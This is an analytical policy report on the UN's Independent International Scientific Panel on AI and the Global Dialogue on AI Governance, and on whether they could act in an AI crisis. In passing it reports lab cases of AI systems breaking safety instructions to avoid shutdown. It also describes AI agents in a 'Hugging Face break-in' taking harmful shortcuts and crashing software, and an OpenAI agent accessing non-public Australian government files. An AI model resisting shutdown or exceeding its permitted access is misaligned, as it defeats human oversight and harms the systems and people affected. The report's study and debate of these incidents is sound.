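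The comparison has a serious flaw. In 2001 the United States was asking other governments to act against an enemy that had attacked it. After an accident at an American AI company, it would have to accept foreign scrutiny of a business it regards as a strategic asset. The source of the shock therefore probably matters more than its size. If a Chinese system caused the damage, the US government might well demand an international investigation, and China would have reason to refuse. The two countries would have the strongest common interest if a system harmed both and neither could tell where it had come from. A neutral group of scientists would then be useful to both.

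The 2026 incidents give more support to a less hopeful reading, in which the major powers respond to shocks by turning to each other and to their own companies. The United States and China announced their incident channel 71 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and the White House accord followed four days later. During the same weeks the UN received speeches, appeals and a brief. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. The US government still opposed new global controls, even though a close ally had been harmed.

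This evidence is limited because the incidents did little lasting damage, and the US government may react differently to a disaster than to a warning. Trump and Xi also had trade and security to discuss, and might have opened an AI channel without the Hugging Face incident. But the pattern matches the oil embargo and the 2008 financial crisis, when the United States took the lead outside the body that already had a mandate. It also fits the objections to UN authority that American officials raised on grounds of sovereignty before any incident. A government with those objections has no obvious reason to drop them when the stakes rise, and might hold to them more firmly.

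The history of nuclear weapons shows that talks between the two leading powers need not shut the UN out for good. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in June 1963 and, with Britain, agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. In 1967 the two powers put forward identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly endorsed it in 1968, and the treaty's third article gave the existing International Atomic Energy Agency the job of inspecting states that had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

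So an international body did gain stronger powers after a shock, but this took nearly six years, and those powers did not cover the weapons of the two countries that had caused the crisis. The United States and China could make a similar bargain over AI, dealing with each other directly and letting an international agency check everyone else's laboratories. Many developing countries would call that unfair, with good reason, and they have the votes in the Assembly to say so. They might still prefer it to no inspections.

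Supporters of the Panel cannot wait for a friendlier American president before starting to select its next members. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, after the high-level review and only 22 days before the current members' terms end. Supporters will therefore probably have to win another vote over the present US government's objection. They won the last one easily, with a list that the Secretary-General had put forward and a text that no rival power had sponsored.

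## Would governments trust the Panel's findings in a crisis?

Most governments could not check the Panel's findings for themselves in the weeks after an AI crisis. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. A health minister whose hospitals had lost their computers would have to judge a short text from the Panel about a system that only its maker could examine. She would probably go by who wrote it, who paid them, and whether their earlier work had proved accurate. The Panel therefore has to make its authorship and funding clear, and build a record of accurate work, before a crisis happens.

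Oweke describes the trust such a body needs as a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments see it as legitimate if it responds to their priorities and represents countries like theirs. Its credibility depends on rigorous methods and the freedom to publish evidence that governments dislike. Too much government involvement makes the findings look negotiated, but if scientists shut governments out, officials may see no reason to use the findings. Oweke expects the Panel's choices before its first annual report to decide whether it becomes an authority.

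Governments already wanted different things from the Panel when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts*, the United Kingdom thought governments would use the Panel's reports widely only if they trusted its independence and rigour, while Iran wanted developing countries to be heard. An emergency brief that a handful of specialists wrote in a week might satisfy neither country.

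### Four months from first meeting to first report

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report in "about a month and a half", using figures up to May.

The report covers seven domains: the science of AI and where it is heading; its uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance and reliability.

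The Panel's main warning is that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test that experts designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Private companies produced 91% of notable new models in 2025. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and cited laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

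The Panel also gave considerable space to benefits and uncertainties. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness, and the screening worked because a care network could treat the patients it identified. On jobs, the Panel cited American evidence of a 15% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish studies that found almost no effect.

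The Panel's most important finding for a crisis is what it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments want solid evidence before they take major decisions on AI, but if they wait for it they may miss the chance to prevent harm. The Panel would face the same dilemma after a crisis. It could publish before it had enough evidence, or wait for more and publish after governments had already decided.

Companies would hold much of the missing evidence. The Panel found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

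The Panel worked quickly, which led to an error in its report. In the executive summary, it wrote that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. Later in the report, the figure is roughly 60% of employment in the United States, and the comparison year is 1940. This error does little harm in a general survey, but in an emergency brief, a similar error about which version of a system was unsafe would give a hostile government a reason to dismiss the rest of the brief.

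It is also hard to tell how much the members agreed. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", but the disclaimer describes only a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot see which points members disputed. Ressa said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, which moved the text towards the centre. After a shock, governments would ask mostly about contested matters, where this method would be slowest.

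Still, she said differences between nations had not been the hardest part. Members from countries including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel produced a common text in four months. That is probably the best evidence so far that the Panel could agree on something in an emergency.

### What other scientific assessments do differently

| Assessment | Time per report | Review of drafts | Role of governments |
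|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's preliminary report | 4 months | Wider consultation with outside experts planned for after publication | Appointed the members; did not approve the text |
| International AI Safety Report | About a year between full editions, with shorter updates | Outside experts comment | Nominate advisers who comment; do not approve the text |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 6 to 7 years per cycle | Several rounds, by experts and governments | Help to set the questions; approve the summary line by line |

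The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The UK government published the first full edition in January 2025. An update followed in October 2025, and the second edition came out on 3 February 2026. This schedule suggests that scientists can review a broad AI assessment properly and still publish about once a year.

But it is not a fully independent check on the Panel. The two share a chair, and the Panel cites the second edition as its source for the evidence dilemma and for several findings on safety and governance. If the two reports agreed about an accident, a sceptical government could reasonably ask whether the agreement came from two separate groups of scientists.

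IPCC reports take much longer because governments review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. This gives governments a chance to soften the findings, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But a government that has approved a sentence about sea levels cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of outsiders. No government has approved the Panel's findings in this way, and the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members.

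Line-by-line approval would be far too slow in an emergency. Governments could still have a stake in the work if they chose the question and let the scientists answer it. The Panel wrote in its report that it is ready to take on new tasks set by member states, so a group of governments could ask for an urgent assessment without changing the 2025 resolution. A brief requested by, say, 60 governments would be harder to ignore than one the Panel chose to write.

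The Panel could also adopt two IPCC practices that take little time. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, and it uses fixed terms for probability, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. The Panel's first report has no such terms, so an official who reads that something "may" happen cannot tell whether the scientists consider it probable or only possible.

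### Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm?

Some of the Panel's critics think it pays too little attention to the people and companies that build AI. Salvaggio's *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) traces the definition of AI through official documents. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as designed to operate with varying autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. The Panel wrote of systems that "perceive, learn and act", and its definition mentions neither objectives nor anyone who sets them.

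Salvaggio argues that the omission could spread into government policies everywhere because governments will use the report as a reference. He also objects to the Panel treating data as a form of "experience", because this makes software sound human. He connects this to Bengio's work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), which he thinks draws attention to what AI systems can do and away from who designs them to do it.

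He is more convincing about the definition than about the report as a whole. He acknowledges that the Panel, in a passage on influence and persuasion, identified design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. Elsewhere the Panel wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. At the launch, Bengio told reporters that humans develop the technology "under societal rules and incentives". But legislators are more likely to copy a definition than a passage on market concentration. The Panel could fix the definition in its 2027 report by adding a few words about the people who design AI systems and choose their objectives.

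Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a sharper attack on the Panel's September brief about the Hugging Face break-in, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Virginia Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so at least one of these critics did not oppose the idea.

They question why the Panel started with this incident and why it treated the break-in as a problem of AI agents. They see a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces its rules.

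The Panel may have chosen this case because the companies and METR had published unusually detailed accounts of it. If so, a company that says nothing about an accident might escape the Panel's attention.

They also object that the brief's wording moves blame from the company to the software, as when the Panel wrote that agent activity caused a program called Artifactory to fail. The Panel had tried to prevent this reading by stating in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply humanlike minds. It added that the behaviour followed from companies' deliberate choices about training and deployment.

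Tucker and colleagues consider this disclaimer inadequate because the Panel went on to write that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the sake of the group. The criticism is fair, since "willingly" attributes a motive that a log of messages cannot prove. But the critics are too certain when they treat the agents' written reasoning as merely plausible text. In its July report, the Panel was more careful, calling such reasoning a promising way to understand a model but warning that researchers must make sure it is faithful.

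The critics also believe that the Panel favoured technical fixes over legal liability. They object to the space it gave to human marginalisation and extinction, when it admitted that nobody can reliably estimate how likely these outcomes are. They argue that companies' liability for misconduct already justifies action. The Panel did discuss liability, but said it raises difficult questions about what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover.

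Liability would do little in the first weeks of a crisis, because courts take years and a minister would need to know quickly whether the same model was still running elsewhere. The argument matters more for what governments do afterwards. Strengthening a panel of scientists is an obvious response if they regard the accident as a scientific puzzle, but if they regard it as corporate negligence, they may prefer to give money and power to inspectors and prosecutors rather than to the Panel.

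### Members, employers and donors

Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* claims that more than two thirds of the Panel's members come from the Global North or hold dual nationality. The membership list in the preliminary report looks more balanced, with 19 of the 40 members from Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Israel and Australia, and 21 from elsewhere, including eight from Africa. The magazine's figure may still be right, because the list does not show second nationalities. But a West African government that wanted to understand a finding could call a member from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Nigeria or Senegal.

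Members' employers are a bigger problem. Oweke counts four members who work mainly at large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. The report lists members' countries but not their employers. In the executive summary, the Panel's first detailed example of a useful application is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Nothing suggests that Barral influenced the choice, and AlphaFold would belong in almost any such report, but a reader who learned about her job from a newspaper might still wonder whether she did.

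People from industry can be useful on the Panel because they know how laboratories train and test models, and may notice when a company's account of an accident leaves something out. To use that knowledge without losing trust, the Panel needs a public rule on when these members must step aside.

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, including Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, wrote in Tech Policy Press that the Panel had not shown how it secures its independence. They found no declarations of individual members' interests and no explanation of how the Panel handles disagreement. The report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of improper influence.

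The researchers compared the Panel with other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. The researchers wanted the Panel to publish roughly the kind of note that the editors of Tech Policy Press put under the article, disclosing that they too had received money from the Omidyar Network.

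The researchers also pointed out that the Panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. For example, the report has a box on Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software. The Panel's sources for the flaws include Anthropic's own announcement and an article by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla could confirm the flaws in its own browser, but the Panel did not say whether anyone had checked Anthropic's other examples.

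The Panel has some protection from outside influence. Its members are formally UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on the content. But a member's salary or shares can still influence them without anyone giving instructions.

Some governments may also doubt the Panel's independence from the UN. The Panel's report called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and said a fund proposed by Guterres might help poorer countries. Both remarks are mild, and the Panel avoided formal recommendations because they would politicise its work, Bengio told reporters in July. But the UN's technology envoy coordinates the Panel's secretariat. An American official who suspects the UN of seeking more authority could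 quote both remarks against the Panel.

### What the members said on 21 September

Several members spoke at an event in New York on the day the Panel published its brief on loss of control. A reporter asked about public warnings from people who had left AI companies, one of whom had said developers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa said people talked about AI as if it would either kill everyone or hardly mattered, when the truth was more nuanced. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

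All three asked for evidence before alarm, so they differed mainly in emphasis. But they have sounded different on other days. In the press release for the July report (United Nations, 2026), Ressa said the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. Two days after the New York event, Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers were real and imminent. A government could quote them in support of almost any policy it already preferred.

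During an emergency, a speaker's employer could affect public trust as much as what the speaker says. An AI company executive who warns against fear may be right, but people in the affected countries would have reason to discount the advice. The Panel could ask its two co-chairs to speak for it until it has published a text, and ask other members to mention their employers in interviews.

### Which weaknesses would matter most in the first weeks?

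Regional balance and the wording of a definition would matter little in the first weeks of a crisis. The dispute about liability would matter later, when governments decided whom to punish and which institutions to strengthen. The limit on covering military matters could cause delay earlier, because the Panel reads it broadly. Its report excluded even the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain.

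Trust in the Panel would suffer most if it relied on evidence that only a company held and had not disclosed its members' interests. Suppose the accident happened at a company that employed a Panel member, and the Panel published a brief in the third week based mostly on the company's account. If the account turned out to be wrong, people would ask whether that member had helped to write the brief. The Panel could recover from an honest mistake, like the one in the first expert report on Chernobyl, if everyone could see how it had happened, but it would struggle if it also had to explain its conflict-of-interest rules.

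Governments might not trust even an accurate brief. If the company involved were American, China could call the brief a whitewash, and the United States could do the same after a Chinese accident. The countries with the least information of their own would then have to choose between competing accounts.

The Panel cannot force a company to open its records, but it can take other steps to make its findings easier to trust without a General Assembly vote. It could publish its members' declarations of interest and a rule on recusal. In every brief, it could mark whether each central claim comes from the company, outside investigators or the Panel's own reasoning. A minister could then see which conclusions depend on the company having told the truth. The Panel could also publish members' disagreements instead of negotiating a consensus, which would save time.

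All of this could be ready before the annual report due for the May 2027 Dialogue. Publishing the declarations might embarrass some members, and one or two might resign. The Panel could cope with that far more easily before a crisis than during one.

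## What are the two bodies worth if no crisis comes?

The Dialogue's stated aim, according to the 2025 General Assembly resolution quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close "the digital divides between and within countries". The Assembly did not set it up for emergencies, and none of the seven subjects it listed for discussion is about accidents. Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025), a reprinted UN News report, nevertheless counted sharing "significant AI incidents" among the Dialogue's tasks.

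Whether the two bodies matter mainly for crises depends on how their usefulness in a crisis compares with the value of the work governments asked them to do. The first Dialogue is the best evidence of what that work looks like.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, which is close to the co-chairs' figures for registrations. Five days before the meeting, Guterres had promised "every nation at the same table" (UN, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026), but at least 30 of the 193 member states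 sent no delegation.

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had spent six months consulting governments and others, who sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing). This matters for the crisis argument because only governments could vote to give either body stronger powers.

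The organisers grouped the seven subjects into four themes. The last column draws mainly on ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

| Theme | Subjects from the resolution | Points that speakers raised |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects | AI should work in local languages and use less energy and water |
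| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, data and models | Poorer countries need help with testing AI, buying it and reporting incidents |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safety; compatible approaches to governance | Safeguards should cover a system's whole life; countries need shared standards, not identical rules |
| Human rights | Rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Children need protection from unsafe AI companions; some uses need red lines |

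Ministers from developing countries mostly talked about being able to use and shape AI. In the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second afternoon, Indonesia's minister asked for access to computing, AI in local languages and voluntary financing, and described her country's position as "capacity before compliance". The Maldives' minister, whose country has about half a million people on a thousand islands, wanted the quality of public services not to depend on how far people live from the capital. Rwanda's minister complained that African companies struggle to grow when every market has different rules.

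Richer countries talked more about rules and safety. The EU described its risk-based legislation, and Germany said it would set up a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who stressed adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta wrote about the "absence" of the United States from the same meeting, which suggests its delegation made little impression.

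Some governments made specific offers. Thailand invited other countries to use it as a testing ground for applying global principles, and Chile proposed a network of test environments under common rules. Russia offered to share its experience of training language models on national values.

López had told reporters in April that the process aimed at tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Governments negotiated nothing in Geneva, as their mandate intended, so the main written result was the co-chairs' summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a digest from the UN's digital technology office, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

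- AI can do a great deal for development if countries build the capacity to use it well, as well as getting access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide who benefits, and closing them will take sustained investment.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet because every state belongs to it.

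Almost any government could accept these four points. They include no definition of a serious incident, no common test for AI models and no sum of money. Safety had its own theme in the programme but is not one of the areas of convergence.

At the close, Tammsaar said the gap was now one of "practical mechanisms" rather than principles. He passed on a challenge to bring "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" to New York in 2027.

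### What does a seat give a country?

The main argument for the Dialogue's ordinary work is that it includes countries that other forums leave out. In 2024 the UN's advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent initiatives, such as the OECD's AI principles, and that only seven countries, all developed, had joined every one.

The figure is sound but easy to misuse. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that it covers only initiatives that span several regions. It therefore leaves out the declaration on AI that 49 African countries adopted in Kigali in 2025. It also leaves out the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in 2021, when the United States was not a member. The UN's website for the Dialogue goes too far in claiming that every country has a seat at the table "for the first time".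 The Dialogue is new because it brings governments together regularly to discuss AI governance as a whole.

One practical benefit is information. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) argues that countries short of computing power, data and expertise can join the debate on more equal terms if everyone uses the same scientific assessment. The Panel's preliminary report gave these countries such an assessment without the expense of an AI institute. Germany, which is building its own institute, needs the report much less than the Maldives does.

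The Dialogue also makes it easier to find help. In December 2025 the Assembly asked UN agencies to map their AI training and fellowships, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. In Geneva, three agencies presented an expanded online directory, the UN AI Resource Hub. They had counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 of these initiatives involved more than one body. The UN had produced 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but the count for training and reporting on results was only 152. An official looking for a course for her regulators can now search one directory instead of dozens of agencies, though she might still find more tools than courses.

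Another project, a network linking centres of expertise in different regions, was almost ready to start. One of its organisers, from a Senegalese university, told the meeting that the centres had agreed on a framework for sharing skills, computing and data. Neither project depended on the Dialogue, since the directory had gone online months earlier and the network grew out of the Global Digital Compact. But the meeting gave their organisers a deadline and an audience of governments that might use the projects.

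A seat does not provide computing power. Camelli and de Mooij cite ITU findings that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, and that American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. Attending can also be difficult. Travel is expensive, and in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups asked the secretariat to help participants from developing countries get visas. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the sessions on opportunities and on AI divides at the same time on the first afternoon, so a minister who came alone had to miss one.

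### A more ambitious plan for the Dialogue

In January 2026, Camelli and de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation published a paper, funded by Norway, advising the Dialogue to work towards a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single document with three parts and six annexes.

| Part | Annexes |
|---|---|
| Managing risks | A common framework for evaluating the most advanced models; a declaration on AI and the integrity of information |
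| Distributing rewards | A framework for access to computing, data and skills; guidelines for governments' own use of AI |
| Aligning rules | A mechanism to make national rules compatible; a paper on options for international institutions |

The work would take 24 months. Governments would spend six months agreeing on the outline, a year discussing it at roundtables with technical briefs from the Panel, and six months negotiating a text for the General Assembly. If the 24 months began when the paper was published, they would end in early 2028, some months after the second Dialogue.

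For Geneva itself, Camelli and de Mooij had the more modest goal of settling the Roadmap's structure. They warned against two days of scripted national statements and suggested short, moderated exchanges on a few questions. They argued that delegates could be candid because nobody would be negotiating. They also recommended online and regional consultations, open written submissions, a small secretariat and targets for a balanced mix of participants.

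The organisers did most of what the paper recommended on consultation. They held thematic, regional and virtual meetings from January, invited written submissions and set up a joint secretariat from four parts of the UN. They might have done all this anyway, so the paper may not have influenced them.

They only partly followed the advice on format. The thematic sessions had panel discussions, but delegates then gave remarks they had signed up for beforehand, and the programme reserved three and a half hours for high-level government statements. The civil society coalitions reported that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly. The coalitions also found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, so the paper's targets might have helped.

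The Geneva meeting did not take up the Roadmap. Neither the co-chairs' closing remarks nor UN ODET's digest of their summary mentions a roadmap. The most likely reason is that the plan was meant to end in a negotiated text, and governments had removed a negotiated declaration from the Dialogue's mandate in 2025.

Two of the annexes are worth revisiting because they could be useful both before and after an AI accident. The evaluation framework would give governments shared risk categories and thresholds for when companies must disclose information. The paper on institutions would compare a council, an observatory and a mechanism for coordinating UN agencies, so governments would have worked-out options if a shock made them willing to choose one. Cha and Williams, the co-chairs for 2027, could bring either idea into their consultations without asking anyone to accept the whole Roadmap.

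### Is it mostly talk?

Aneja and Gupta make the sceptical case well, partly because they are not hostile to the Dialogue. Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, a research group in India, spoke in Geneva about poorer countries' lack of capacity to oversee AI. She and Gupta praise the choice of co-chairs from two small countries and the broad consultations. But they point out that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into obligations, and that researchers and campaigners had documented many of the harms years earlier. In their view, governments now need to act on this evidence more than they need another place to discuss it. They add that speakers said little about the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance.

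The meeting's results support them. The four areas of convergence contain no commitments, and some specialists at a Brookings event two weeks later found the meeting's discussion abstract. Others there saw the Dialogue as developing countries' first real opportunity to influence global AI governance.

The two bodies also take up diplomats' time, though how much is harder to measure. López described her mission and Estonia's as quite small, and Tammsaar thanked colleagues who had worked on the Dialogue for the 249 days since his appointment. Within about six weeks that summer, officials who follow AI could also attend a G7 summit, the AI for Good summit, a UN forum on the information society and China's AI conference in Shanghai. The OECD's database already listed 2,220 AI governance initiatives in November 2025.

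So far the Dialogue has added another meeting without replacing any of the smaller ones. In the same week, the ITU held the first meeting of another new body, a commission of about 44 heads of state, company executives and UN officials. Supporters could argue that one universal meeting saves small countries from having to follow dozens of smaller ones, and that argument would be strong if the Dialogue had replaced any of them.

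A better reply is that governments can later take up proposals first raised in talks. In Geneva, Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods to verify them. Four months later in Bridgetown, after the Hugging Face incident, he proposed a framework based on similar ideas. He could have developed it without the Dialogue, but many of the governments he addressed had already heard the outline.

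It is also unclear how those diplomats could have better used their time. In 2024 the UN's advisers saw little support for a strong agency, so the alternative was probably not a binding treaty. Small missions might otherwise have followed rules that others wrote.

The New York meeting will be a fairer test than the first one. If governments arrive with funded commitments, or if a ministry can point to a rule it wrote using the Panel's findings, the sceptics' case will be weaker. A second summary much like the first would suggest they were right.

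### Does the ordinary work help in a crisis or get in the way?

Some ordinary work also prepares governments for an emergency. A government that cannot examine an AI system will struggle to tell whether the system caused a power cut, and will have little to report. Training regulators to test systems and record incidents helps a government buy safer software in a normal year. After an accident, those regulators could also send the Panel test results and incident records, which would be more useful than press reports.

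Personal contacts help too, though the Dialogue's two days of speeches a year cannot match the routine contact the WHO had with health ministries before SARS. The Panel may gain more from working on its briefs with scientists and national institutes than the Dialogue does from its plenaries.

The two kinds of work also compete for the Panel's time. Tanner and colleagues reported in August that the Panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance tools work. After the Hugging Face incident, the Panel wrote its first brief on loss of control. Its second, in November, was on capacity-building, so it had not yet published a brief on any of the three planned subjects. The Panel was right to respond to the incident, but its 40 part-time experts cannot respond to many such events without neglecting subjects that matter more to most governments.

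The political conflict could be more serious. Many developing countries supported the two bodies because they wanted training, computing power and a say in the rules. If the Assembly responded to an accident by paying for emergency staff and incident reporting, these countries could reasonably ask why the UN had found money for that and not for them. They might also fear that new safety rules would restrict the free, open models their own companies depend on. They could then cite Indonesia's phrase "capacity before compliance" as a reason to vote against the changes. In the WHO's pandemic talks, developing countries have refused to share samples and data without a guaranteed share of the vaccines.

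Nuclear history suggests that development aid can also help win support for inspections. In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accepted IAEA inspections and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA still does both jobs, although developing countries have long complained that the technical help depends on voluntary contributions while inspections have a regular budget.

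A similar bargain over AI would need money, and the Bridgetown declaration named no donors for Guterres's capacity-building fund. Governments that want the UN to have a stronger role after an accident could pay into that fund now, because they will need the votes of the countries it is meant to help.
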